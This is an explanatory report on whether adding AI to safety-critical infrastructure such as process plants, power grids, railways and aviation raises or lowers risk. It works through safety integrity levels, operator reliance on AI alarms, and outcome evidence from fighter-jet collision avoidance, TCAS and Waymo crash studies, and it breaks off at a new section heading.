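# Does adding AI to safety-critical infrastructure increase or reduce risk?

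## What does it mean for safety to depend on digital systems?

Governments class power stations, waterworks, railways and hospitals as critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss endangers life or disrupts society. Their operators run the physical equipment through operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control machines. Much of that software already helps keep people alive. Some operators and vendors now want to add artificial intelligence (AI) to it, arguing that AI can detect problems earlier or control processes more precisely than existing software. Critics respond that AI fails in ways older systems do not, and that people who work with it lose the ability to intervene.

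In this debate, "safety", "risk" and "dependence" have fairly narrow engineering meanings. A tank of pressurized gas can illustrate most of them.

### One tank, from sensor to relief valve

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how a process plant responds as pressure builds. In normal operation, a transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to the process control system, a computer that adjusts valves to hold the pressure near its target. If a blockage downstream raises the pressure faster than the control system can correct it, an alarm appears on the operator's screen when the pressure reaches a first threshold. The operator may then have time to intervene, either through the control system or by sending someone to turn a valve by hand.

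If the pressure reaches a second, higher threshold, a separate shutdown system with its own transmitter and controller acts without waiting for the operator. It cuts the signal to a solenoid, which lets a shutdown valve close. If the pressure still rises, a mechanical relief valve opens and sends the gas to a flare.

| Part | Digital? | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | Usually | On a fault that it can detect, it sends zero or an impossible reading, which marks the measurement as worthless |
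| Process control system | Yes | Nothing regulates the pressure; the later layers have to cope |
| Operator's display and alarms | Yes | The operator loses sight of the tank and perhaps the means to act on it; the automatic shutdown still works |
| Shutdown system | The logic is, the valve is not | On loss of power a spring closes the valve, and production stops |
| Relief valve | No | It needs no power or software, but if it sticks shut the tank may leak or burst |

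The table covers parts that stop in an obvious way, but a part that has failed and still appears to work is worse. A shutdown valve that has seized open can go unnoticed until the pressure rises and it fails to close. By Lundteigen's figures, built-in self-tests catch 80 to 99% of the dangerous faults in a safety controller and 70 to 90% of those in a sensor, but often none of those in a shutdown valve. Crews therefore test by hand on a schedule. To test a pressure transmitter, they isolate it from the process, pump it up to the trip pressure and check that the controller registers the right value.

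### Hazard, risk and protection

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the flammable gas. Risk combines how often harm happens with how bad it is. In the companion text *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) writes this as Riskᵢ = Fᵢ × Cᵢ, where Fᵢ is the frequency of hazardous event i (a gas leak, say) and Cᵢ lists the possible consequences, from little or no harm to several deaths. The standard definition of safety is freedom from *unacceptable* risk. Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide how much to accept.

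A safety function is an action that a system must take to prevent or limit harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the main standards in this field, gives an example in its overview of them (IEC, 2022). A valve must open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150, which sets how dependable it has to be. A protection system, such as the tank's shutdown system, is separate equipment that only carries out safety functions.

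Not every hazard calls for a digital safety system. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, gives priority to inherently safe design and similar measures. A tank strong enough for the highest pressure that could occur in it would have much less need for a computer to protect it.

Safety differs from availability, which is the share of time that a service runs. The spring that closes the shutdown valve on a power cut makes the plant safer but also stops it more often, sometimes needlessly, and Lundteigen treats those extra stops as a drawback of putting safety first. Safety also differs from security. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, limits "safety" to physical harm and "security" to the confidentiality, integrity and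 availability of information. A security failure can create a safety problem, as when an intruder raises the tank's trip limit, but safety problems can also arise without an intruder, as when a valve seizes.

Safety and availability are not always separate, though, because in some services an outage can itself be the accident. An oil platform is usually safest when it has shut down, but a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water moving, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that in some situations a safe state exists only as long as control continues.

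Unlike the tank, which has one system to run it and another to protect it, a railway relies on its signalling for both. The signalling's central logic, the interlocking, receives the positions of trains and the state of the points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks), and sets a signal to green only when the section ahead is secure. In the Norwegian system Lundteigen describes, the traffic control centre can request a route but cannot overrule the interlocking. A separate on-board system brakes a train that passes a red signal, but nothing outside the signalling checks that a green one is correct.

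### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each defined by a range of permitted failure probabilities.

| Level | Chance of failing when called on | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
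| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The chance of failing when called on suits functions that act roughly once a year or less, like the tank's shutdown. For functions that act often or continuously, like signalling, the hourly rate of dangerous failure is a better measure. At SIL 4, that rate is equivalent to one dangerous failure every 11,000 to 114,000 years of continuous running.

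IEC illustrates the factors with a plant where, without protection, an accident kills one person about every ten years. A SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years but doesn't make the accident less deadly.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, put ordinary process shutdown at SIL 1 or 2 and last-line protection, such as isolating an oil well, at SIL 3. Process plants seldom need a level above 3 because they spread protection over several layers. Railways rely on SIL 4 because so few other safeguards back up the signalling. A higher level does not necessarily make the whole plant safer. Lundteigen warns that SIL 4 equipment is more complex and harder to maintain, and that it may stop production more often, which can cause further problems.

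Backup components make a function more dependable, but common-cause failure limits the benefit. This is when one cause disables several components meant to back each other up, for instance when a technician applies the same wrong calibration to all of them. *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop paper from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives the example of a pressure-protection loop with three transmitters, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Its failure rates and formulas imply that a single transmitter, tested once a year, would fail to respond about 22 times in 10,000. Three transmitters with no shared causes of failure would fail about 0.2 times in 10,000, an improvement of more than a hundredfold. But the paper assumes that 10% of dangerous failures affect all the transmitters together, which raises the figure to 2.4 in 10,000 and reduces the improvement to about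 ninefold.

Adding more copies of the same device gives little protection against a problem that can make all of them fail. This is one reason Norwegian offshore plants commonly pair an electronic shutdown system with a mechanical relief valve, which is less likely to fail from the same cause.

The Association's loop cuts the risk by a factor of 777, which puts it in the SIL 2 band. The valves account for about four-fifths of the remaining chance of failure and the digital controller for less than 0.2%. The calculation counts only random hardware failures, the kind that come from wear, so the controller's small share does not show that it is the part least worth worrying about. Wrong specifications and programming errors are left out, and IEC gives failures of that kind as the reason for having integrity levels. Software does not wear out, so engineers reach an integrity level for it by controlling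 how they specify, write and check it.

### What counts as AI

The software in these systems ranges from a single readable rule to programs that choose their own actions. Fixed-rule software follows rules an engineer wrote, such as closing a valve if the pressure exceeds the limit. Most controllers and protection systems work this way. A statistical model uses data to estimate a relationship of a known form, such as how demand for gas rises as the temperature falls.

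Machine learning also fits software to data, but it can capture much more complex relationships, and nobody writes out the resulting rule. A large language model is a machine-learning model that takes in and produces text. Its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent, often built around a language model, chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

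CISA counts even fixed-rule automation as AI in the broadest sense, and by that definition infrastructure has run on AI for decades. The definition is too broad to be much help here, because this report is about machine learning, language models and agents. "AI" without a qualifier refers to those.

### Four roles, and where they sit on the network

How an AI system can affect the tank depends as much on its job as on its type. It can analyse stored data away from the running process, advise an operator, control the process, or act as protection.

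Engineers often describe an industrial network by the Purdue model, a stack of numbered levels. Level 0 holds the sensors, valves and motors, and level 1 holds the local controllers that drive them. Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory systems for one process or production line, and level 3 holds the systems that oversee a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. At the lower levels, a wrong output passes through few other systems before it moves machinery.

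| Role | What it would mean for the tank | Purdue levels | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data offline | Predicting from past readings when a valve will need replacing | 3 to 5 | Long-standing for predictive models; language models mostly stay at 4 and 5 |
| Advising an operator | Warning of an early fault, or recommending a setting | 2 and 3 | In use, to an unclear extent |
| Controlling the process | Moving the valve that regulates the pressure | 1 and 2 | Some local controllers run small predictive models |
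| Acting as protection | Deciding when to shut the tank down | 0 and 1, on separate equipment | The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit it |

The evidence for the last column is patchy. CISA sorts AI applications by level but mixes established uses with potential ones. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed reports on American infrastructure for a workshop at Georgetown University. It found that predictive AI had a long history in that infrastructure but only limited use in operational technology, where it found no explicit example of generative AI (the kind that produces text or other content). Real-time control of energy equipment, with people in the loop, was only under consideration. The review is two years old, and many of the reports did not specify the kind of AI, so the lack of examples is weak evidence about current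 use.

The boundary between control and protection is less clear than the table suggests. CISA lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the jobs for small models inside local controllers, which comes close to a protective duty even if nobody has given the model an integrity level. The position is clearer for protection itself. Lundteigen explains the exclusion of AI partly by the standard's demand for a correct specification, which engineers write for a conventional safety system but which is only implicit in a trained model's training data. IEC and ISO published a technical report in 2024 that sets out possible ways forward, and they are now working to turn it into a standard.

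### The switch-off test

People often say that a service "depends on" its computers without saying how much. A practical test is whether the service could run safely with them switched off, and for how long.

Without its control system, the tank could not run for long, but it could stop safely because the shutdown system and the relief valve would remain. The plant depends on the control system much more for its output than for its safety.

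If the shutdown system loses power, a spring closes the valve, so production stops and the tank is safe. The danger comes when the protection is off but the plant is still running, as when operators block the shutdown command so that a crew can test a transmitter without halting production. The tank then operates as before until the pressure next climbs too high. In Lundteigen's example, a safety function is needed once a year and fails one time in 200, which gives one hazardous event every 200 years. If the function were blocked all the time, there would be one a year, minus any that the relief valve prevented. The standard therefore requires plants to track every such outage and to put other measures in place while it lasts.

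A railway that loses its signalling has to halt its trains or move them under slow manual procedures, which keeps passengers safe but stops most of the service. Safety depends most on digital systems where stopping is not an option, as with a reactor's cooling controls or an airliner's flight computers, so designers have to supply backup power or duplicate equipment to keep those functions running.

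The roles for AI also differ in what happens when the system is lost. If a plant loses a model that predicts maintenance needs from stored data, it may replace a valve too early or too late, and weeks could pass before anyone noticed a difference. Losing an AI controller matters within seconds or minutes unless simpler automation or manual control takes over. Blocking an AI protection system while the plant kept running would leave the same gap in protection as blocking any other protection system.

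It is harder to tell whether safety depends on a system that advises operators. On the day it is installed, the operators can work without it, since they did so the day before. Ten years later, safety may depend on the same equipment if the people who could judge the tank's condition from its raw instruments have retired or stopped practising.

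## Does existing reliance on digital systems justify adding AI?

Since software already keeps people safe in so many services, AI can look like one more step along the same road. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, draws the road as a single line for the control rooms that run power grids: slide rule, calculator, computer, internet, AI and then generative AI. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

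1. Safety in critical infrastructure already rests on software.
2. That software made the infrastructure safer.
3. AI is more capable software.
4. So adding AI should make the infrastructure safer still.

Hardly anyone argues directly that existing reliance on digital systems justifies adding AI. The argument usually takes the form of a history of AI or a comparison with an earlier technology that turned out well. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which writes standards for industrial control systems, gives such a history in its 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*. The paper traces AI from rule-based "expert systems" in the 1960s through neural networks in control systems from the 1980s and machine learning for maintenance in the 1990s to generative AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance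 Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), compares AI to the internet and GPS, and expects it to move aviation safety from investigating accidents to preventing them. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, asked in its 2023 roadmap what new processes and standards would "unlock the potential of AI to further improve" the safety of air transport, which assumes that AI has this potential.

ISA, the FAA and EASA all attach conditions to the use of AI. ISA calls AI "immature and poorly understood" and says it lacks a well-established assurance regime, meaning an agreed way to justify confidence in its safety. The FAA adds that an AI system introduced to improve safety becomes safety-critical itself. In 2026 EASA described its aim as useful innovation that maintains aviation's safety expectations, a much more modest goal than making flying safer.

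### The case from missed warnings

A much better argument for AI starts with the mistakes operators already make. They overlook warnings, misread instruments and pick the wrong response, and some of those mistakes kill people. Conventional software can add to the problem, because every sensor with a threshold is another source of alarms. Kroposki notes that even ordinary weather can set off many alarms in a grid control room, and gives 1,000 an hour as the scale of an alarm flood. At that rate, one arrives every 3.6 seconds, and the operator has to work out which of them share a cause while deciding what to do. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in 2022 and lists data overload and operators' growing mental load among the problems that AI could ease.

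Kroposki's employer, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing a tool for this that uses language models. In Kroposki's example, measurements stop arriving from several substations, lines overload and the grid's frequency falls. The tool proposes restarting the data link, recalculating the power flows and changing the generators' output, and it finds the emergency procedure that may apply. The operator approves or rejects each proposal. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can help its staff make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments.

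Aviation's large volume of data consists mostly of records. More than 200 operators share safety data through a programme that the FAA and the industry launched in 2007, and the agency says its older tools could no longer handle the volume. Machine learning can search millions of safety reports, accounts of close calls and maintenance logs for patterns that human analysts could not find at that scale.

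If such tools do catch warnings that people miss, then leaving them out also causes deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because a regulator who keeps a tool out may never learn which accident it would have prevented. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the four premises, since it would apply equally to an industry that had never used a computer. It depends on evidence that a particular tool, in the buyer's intended use, prevents more harm than it causes.

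### How far the premises hold

Safety-critical infrastructure does already rely on digital systems, but that reliance only shows how much a service would lose without them. It doesn't show how rarely those systems fail, or whether adding more would help. A town may draw all its water from one reservoir even if that reservoir is contaminated, and piping in an untested second supply would not make the water cleaner.

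Existing dependence is, if anything, a reason to hold additions to a higher standard, because a fault in one could interrupt a service that people cannot do without. RAND Europe warns in *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* that reliance on AI can create weaknesses that ordinary performance and compliance measures do not capture well, such as dependence on a few suppliers or a gradual loss of staff skills. It also finds limited information about where British infrastructure uses AI and how much depends on it. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI also cited risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

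At least some kinds of automation have improved safety, but that is evidence for software combined with the process used to assure it. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA credits aviation's safety record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and the management of risks once aircraft are in service. Cockpit software went through that process, and the record leaves out any software that failed the tests and never flew. The record therefore supports adding AI only to the extent that the same process works on AI, and the FAA wrote in the roadmap that the industry had no method for assuring AI. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems*, Perez Cerrolaza, Cazorla and colleagues (2023) likewise describe reconciling AI with safety engineering and its standards as an open challenge.

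The third premise uses "capable" ambiguously. The word can mean that a system does many things or that it does one thing dependably. AI is more capable in the first sense, but safety integrity levels measure only the second. A language model that can summarize alarms and explain a procedure has no advantage over a simple rule at closing a valve when the pressure gets too high.

Even where AI detects more than people can, the benefit depends on having time to check its findings. The FAA uses its new tools to support safety experts, who still make the safety decisions. An analyst can spend a week checking a suspicious pattern in runway incidents, but a plant operator with rising pressure in a tank may have only minutes. The FAA's success with stored data, if it comes, would therefore be little evidence of how AI would perform in a control loop.

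Some of what made older safety software trustworthy does carry over to AI.

| Feature of conventional safety software | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| A written specification | In part. Engineers can specify the task and an acceptable error rate, but the training data determines much of the behaviour |
| Logic that an engineer can trace | Mostly not, especially in large models |
| A narrow function | For a model that only forecasts pressure, yes; for a general-purpose language model, no |
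| Behaviour that changes only when someone changes it | Yes, if the developer fixes the model before use |
| Separate protection, and routine tests of sensors and valves | Yes, as long as the AI has no part in them |

The missing specification matters because testers check a system against its specification. A trip pressure gives them an exact value to check, but nobody can write down every combination of readings that a model should flag as "an early fault".

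A fixed model also needs rechecking after it is validated because, as *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* points out, operating conditions, data quality and equipment can all change. This is partly true of ordinary software too, since a new pump can make an old trip limit wrong, but an engineer can read the limit and see that it is out of date.

The third premise is therefore weaker for some kinds of AI than for others. The FAA reports that the latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance replaced scenario-based logic with weighted risk models developed through machine learning. Those models perform a single, narrow task, and general-purpose models differ much more from the software behind the existing safety record. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity. They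 conclude that growing use of general-purpose models in infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle. Kroposki places the slide rule and generative AI in one progression, despite this difference between narrow and general-purpose systems.

Emergencies pose a further problem for the conclusion, because a model fitted to past data may have the least to go on then. Kroposki wants future control rooms to automate especially in an emergency, when operators have the least time. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that when AI is designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent, it struggles with cascading failures, in which one breakdown sets off the next, and with crises outside its training assumptions. They would limit its autonomy according to how complex the task is and how severe the consequences are.

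Kroposki opens with the record cold of February 2021, which pushed electricity demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, and lists a typical winter peak as 57 and an extreme one as 67. A model trained only on earlier winters would have had no example of demand that high. It might have coped anyway, and fixed rules and tired operators also have trouble with unprecedented events. We can't tell from results on ordinary days which would have done better.

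### The internet as a precedent

Kroposki and the FAA both treat the internet as a technology that proved worthwhile. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2026) draws the opposite lesson. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern repeating with AI, with more at stake. A failure in a bank's model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's AI-enabled control system might cut off power or water.

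Pendleton and colleagues worry in particular about AI and infrastructure depending on each other. AI increasingly helps to run power, transport and communications networks, while AI itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A large outage could therefore take away a tool that operators had counted on for the recovery. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to gradually displace workers, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course. They want safeguards now because they expect changes to become harder and more expensive as AI becomes embedded.

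None of this justifies keeping AI out of safety-critical infrastructure. Pendleton and colleagues list safer transport and faster detection of weaknesses in operational technology among AI's benefits, and they think current investment is strong enough to cover the cost of making AI more resilient. They object that AI is being adopted faster than safeguards are being developed. The extent of adoption is less clear. They describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, whereas two years earlier Crichton and colleagues found only limited use in operational technology. Both may be right, given how much AI changed in between.

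The comparison with the internet has limits. Crichton and colleagues, who draw the same parallel, note that connectivity gave attackers new ways in but also let operators monitor and run equipment remotely. We can't conclude that utilities became less safe overall without weighing the benefits against the risks. The comparison is also about attacks, but an AI model can fail without being attacked.

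The precedent does support a warning about timing, because utilities could use remote monitoring as soon as they connected but have been paying to defend those connections for decades. Coldicutt and colleagues describe a similar pattern with AI, in which measurable safety improvements often come with new harms that take longer to appear or are harder to reproduce. Many of these harms, such as the strain on workers' mental health or a data centre's use of local drinking water, fall outside safety in the engineering sense. But an operator who counts only the quick, measurable effects of an AI system will tend to overrate it.

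Designers can also avoid some of the two-way dependence. Kroposki notes that the security rules for the North American grid do not currently allow cloud services, and the laboratory wants its model to run on the utility's own premises, even on a laptop. Such a tool would keep working if a distant data centre failed. However, Kroposki also lists a mix of on-site and cloud computing among the ways to make future control rooms cheaper, so these tools may not stay independent of distant data centres.

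### What one alarm does to the risk

Determining whether a particular AI system makes a particular plant safer requires comparing the plant's safety with and without that system. Neither the hopeful precedent nor the worrying one can settle the question.

Suppose that a plant has ten dangerous upsets a year and its operators miss 5% of them, which leaves 0.5 unhandled. The plant then installs an AI alarm that flags 90% of upsets. The operators miss only 1% of the flagged ones. Of the unflagged ones they miss some share, m, so the number of unhandled upsets a year becomes:

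10 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × m) = 10 × (0.009 + 0.1m)

| Share of unflagged upsets that operators miss (m) | Unhandled upsets a year | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 72% fewer |
| 30% | 0.39 | 22% fewer |
| 41% | 0.50 | No change |
| 60% | 0.69 | 38% more |

If operators stay as watchful as before and the upsets the alarm misses are no harder to catch than the rest, operators will still miss only 5% of those unflagged upsets (m = 5%). The alarm then prevents almost three-quarters of the misses, and a plant without it would have 0.36 more unhandled upsets a year. If m rises to 60%, the plant is more dangerous with the alarm than without it, even though the alarm still detects 90% of upsets.

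Two things might make m high. First, people may come to rely on the alarm and assume that all is well when it doesn't sound, which is a form of automation bias. Second, the cases the AI misses may be those with faint or unfamiliar signs, which people also find hard to spot.

Only reliance on the alarm can make the plant less safe than it was before. Suppose the operators always missed 1% of the nine upsets a year that the AI can flag, so the alarm doesn't help with those. These account for 0.09 of the 0.5 upsets they used to miss each year, and the other 0.41 must come from the tenth upset, which the AI doesn't flag. Their miss rate on that upset, m, is then 41% simply because it is hard, and the plant is exactly as safe as it was. If the tenth upset were any harder, the operators would have missed more than 0.5 a year before the alarm was added, so difficulty alone can't raise m above 41%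 unless the alarm also makes them worse at the upsets it flags. If m is 60%, they are missing upsets that they used to catch.

A better alarm could solve the problem, but only if its accuracy holds for real upsets, including rare ones, and lasts. If it flagged 96% of upsets, the plant would have just under 0.5 unhandled upsets a year, even if the operators missed every unflagged one. But if the operators stopped looking for upsets themselves and detection slipped back to 90% through model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, the plant would have 1.09 unhandled upsets a year, more than twice as many as before it bought the alarm.

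The formula also leaves out false alarms. If operators learn from them to dismiss the AI's warnings, the 1% miss rate on flagged upsets will rise. If it returned to 5%, the benefit would disappear even with m at 5%. False alarms can also cause needless shutdowns, which carry some danger.

The alarm can also create new hazards, for instance if it identifies the wrong cause and an operator opens the wrong valve. With m at 30%, the alarm prevents 0.11 unhandled upsets a year, so one new upset of that kind every nine years would cancel the gain. With m at 5%, one about every three years would cancel it.

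If an upset goes unhandled, the plant's shutdown system can still prevent an accident. If that system fails one time in 200, as in Lundteigen's example, 0.5 unhandled upsets a year lead to one hazardous event every 400 years, and 0.69 lead to one about every 290 years. The shutdown system limits the damage from even a harmful alarm, as long as it works independently of the alarm. But a faulty transmitter that feeds both could disable them in the same upset.

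## Where have automation and AI measurably reduced harm?

For a few systems, researchers have counted outcomes with and without the system, which is the comparison needed in the alarm example. The longest records are for fixed-rule software in aircraft. Records for machine learning are shorter, and the best are for driverless taxis and colonoscopy (examining the bowel with a camera).

### Automatic recovery in fighter jets

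Fighter pilots often die by flying a working aircraft into the ground. Some pass out in a hard turn, while others lose track of which way is up or stare too long at a target. Such crashes cause about 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, an American fighter. By the time the US Air Force was preparing a remedy, these crashes had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

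The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16s since 2014. The pilot loads a digital terrain map before take-off. In flight, the software locates the jet by GPS and inertial navigation, builds a profile of the highest ground ahead, and keeps recalculating the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and then pulled up at five times the force of gravity (5 g). When that path touches the profile, the software takes over, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

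The timing matters because a system that takes over too early interferes with the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that pilots in test dives did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set the takeover for when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for a pilot but not for a computer. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In 103 test flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

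Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits the collision avoidance system with saving ten aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a higher total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Eleven pilots in just under six years is nearly two a year, close to the earlier rate of deaths. The comparison is rough because the fleet changed and older F-16s did not have the system, but the two rates would be similar if the system were preventing most of these crashes. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of them is weaker evidence, because officials were already using that figure before the system entered service.

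Counting a "save" also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. That is sometimes easy, as with a student Shapiro describes who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The jet righted itself when he was less than four seconds from impact. The system's first save is harder to judge, because the pilot was awake and pulled 7 g to help.

The most useful comparison is with the F-16's earlier warning systems. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the laboratory, told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that engineers had already put six different ones on the jet and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The systems addressed the right hazard, but their warnings could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

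Auto GCAS worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force nearly missed out on its benefits. The programme stopped because of an analysis that listed accidents without the hours flown. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found the omission when he reviewed the analysis in 2003. He told Shapiro that once he added the flying hours, it became clear that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow reactions or incapacitated pilots, not from combat or mechanical failure.

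### Collision warnings between airliners

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that guards against mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals, independently of air traffic control, and when it detects a risk of collision it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) describes it as a last resort. Pilots have to obey at once, even if a controller has told them otherwise (Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation, *Resolution advisories*, 2025).

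Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to compare the rates with and without TCAS directly. Between 1970 and 2025, worldwide jet traffic grew about eightfold while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to around one per 650 million flight hours. Air traffic control and pilot training also improved over that period, so TCAS accounts for only part of the decline. Engineers therefore estimate its contribution by simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters between aircraft and found that when both crews followed TCAS instructions, the risk of a near-collision was 1.59% of the risk without it.

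The condition about both crews is hard to meet. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports a study of 12 months of European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of the instructions correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Radar doesn't show exactly what a crew did, but Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), who assessed radar recordings for Europe's air traffic agency, EUROCONTROL, also found that crews often flew the instructions incorrectly. They found aircraft flying daily with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives no instructions. EUROCONTROL (2022) considers the safety benefit of TCAS significant but says poor responses would seriously degrade it. The 1.59% therefore describes what the equipment could achieve. The real benefit is smaller, and how much smaller depends on the pilots.

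Two other fixed-rule systems act without waiting for a person. Automatic train protection compares a train's speed and position with what the signals allow and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Automatic emergency braking in cars measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is closing, and brakes when a crash is likely. Train protection is judged by the number of collisions per train mile that follow a passed red signal, and emergency braking by comparing rear-end crashes per mile in cars with and without it. Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, says researchers have long compared crash rates this way for features such as emergency braking and now apply the method to driverless cars.

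### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars, which rely heavily on machine learning, have the best outcome data of any AI system considered here. The company's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Human Progress's summary, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. Because Waymo ran the study itself, an independent comparison is valuable even if it is smaller.

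*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, compares crashes involving driverless cars with those of human drivers. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports to the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the remaining 736 accounts to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

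Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%). Counting every "maybe" as a crash raised Waymo's rate, but deciding what a reasonable person would report is still subjective.

Teoh and colleagues' results and Waymo's latest figures agree closely overall but much less well in San Francisco:

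| Injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles covered | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo cars | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% lower | 82% lower |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |
| Difference in San Francisco | 76% lower | 90% lower |

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. That probably explains much of the remaining gap. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark,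 but the size of its advantage depends a lot on which human drivers it is compared with.

The comparisons also share some weaknesses. Both take the mileage from Waymo and the crashes from reports that companies file. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Empty cars lower the number of injuries without better driving, but they don't explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe".

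Some crash types are too rare for firm conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below to 269% above. Over far more miles, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. Deaths are even rarer. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so Waymo's record of none is very weak evidence. Its later figures are more informative about severe harm in general, with about three crashes involving serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark.

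These results don't apply to driverless cars in general, because Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes that met Teoh and colleagues' standard. Without its mileage, they could not say whether that was better or worse than human driving. Waymo's staff can also assist its cars remotely, so the results don't measure the machine-learning software alone. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the results encouraging "on a limited scale" and says that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

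### Finding growths in the bowel

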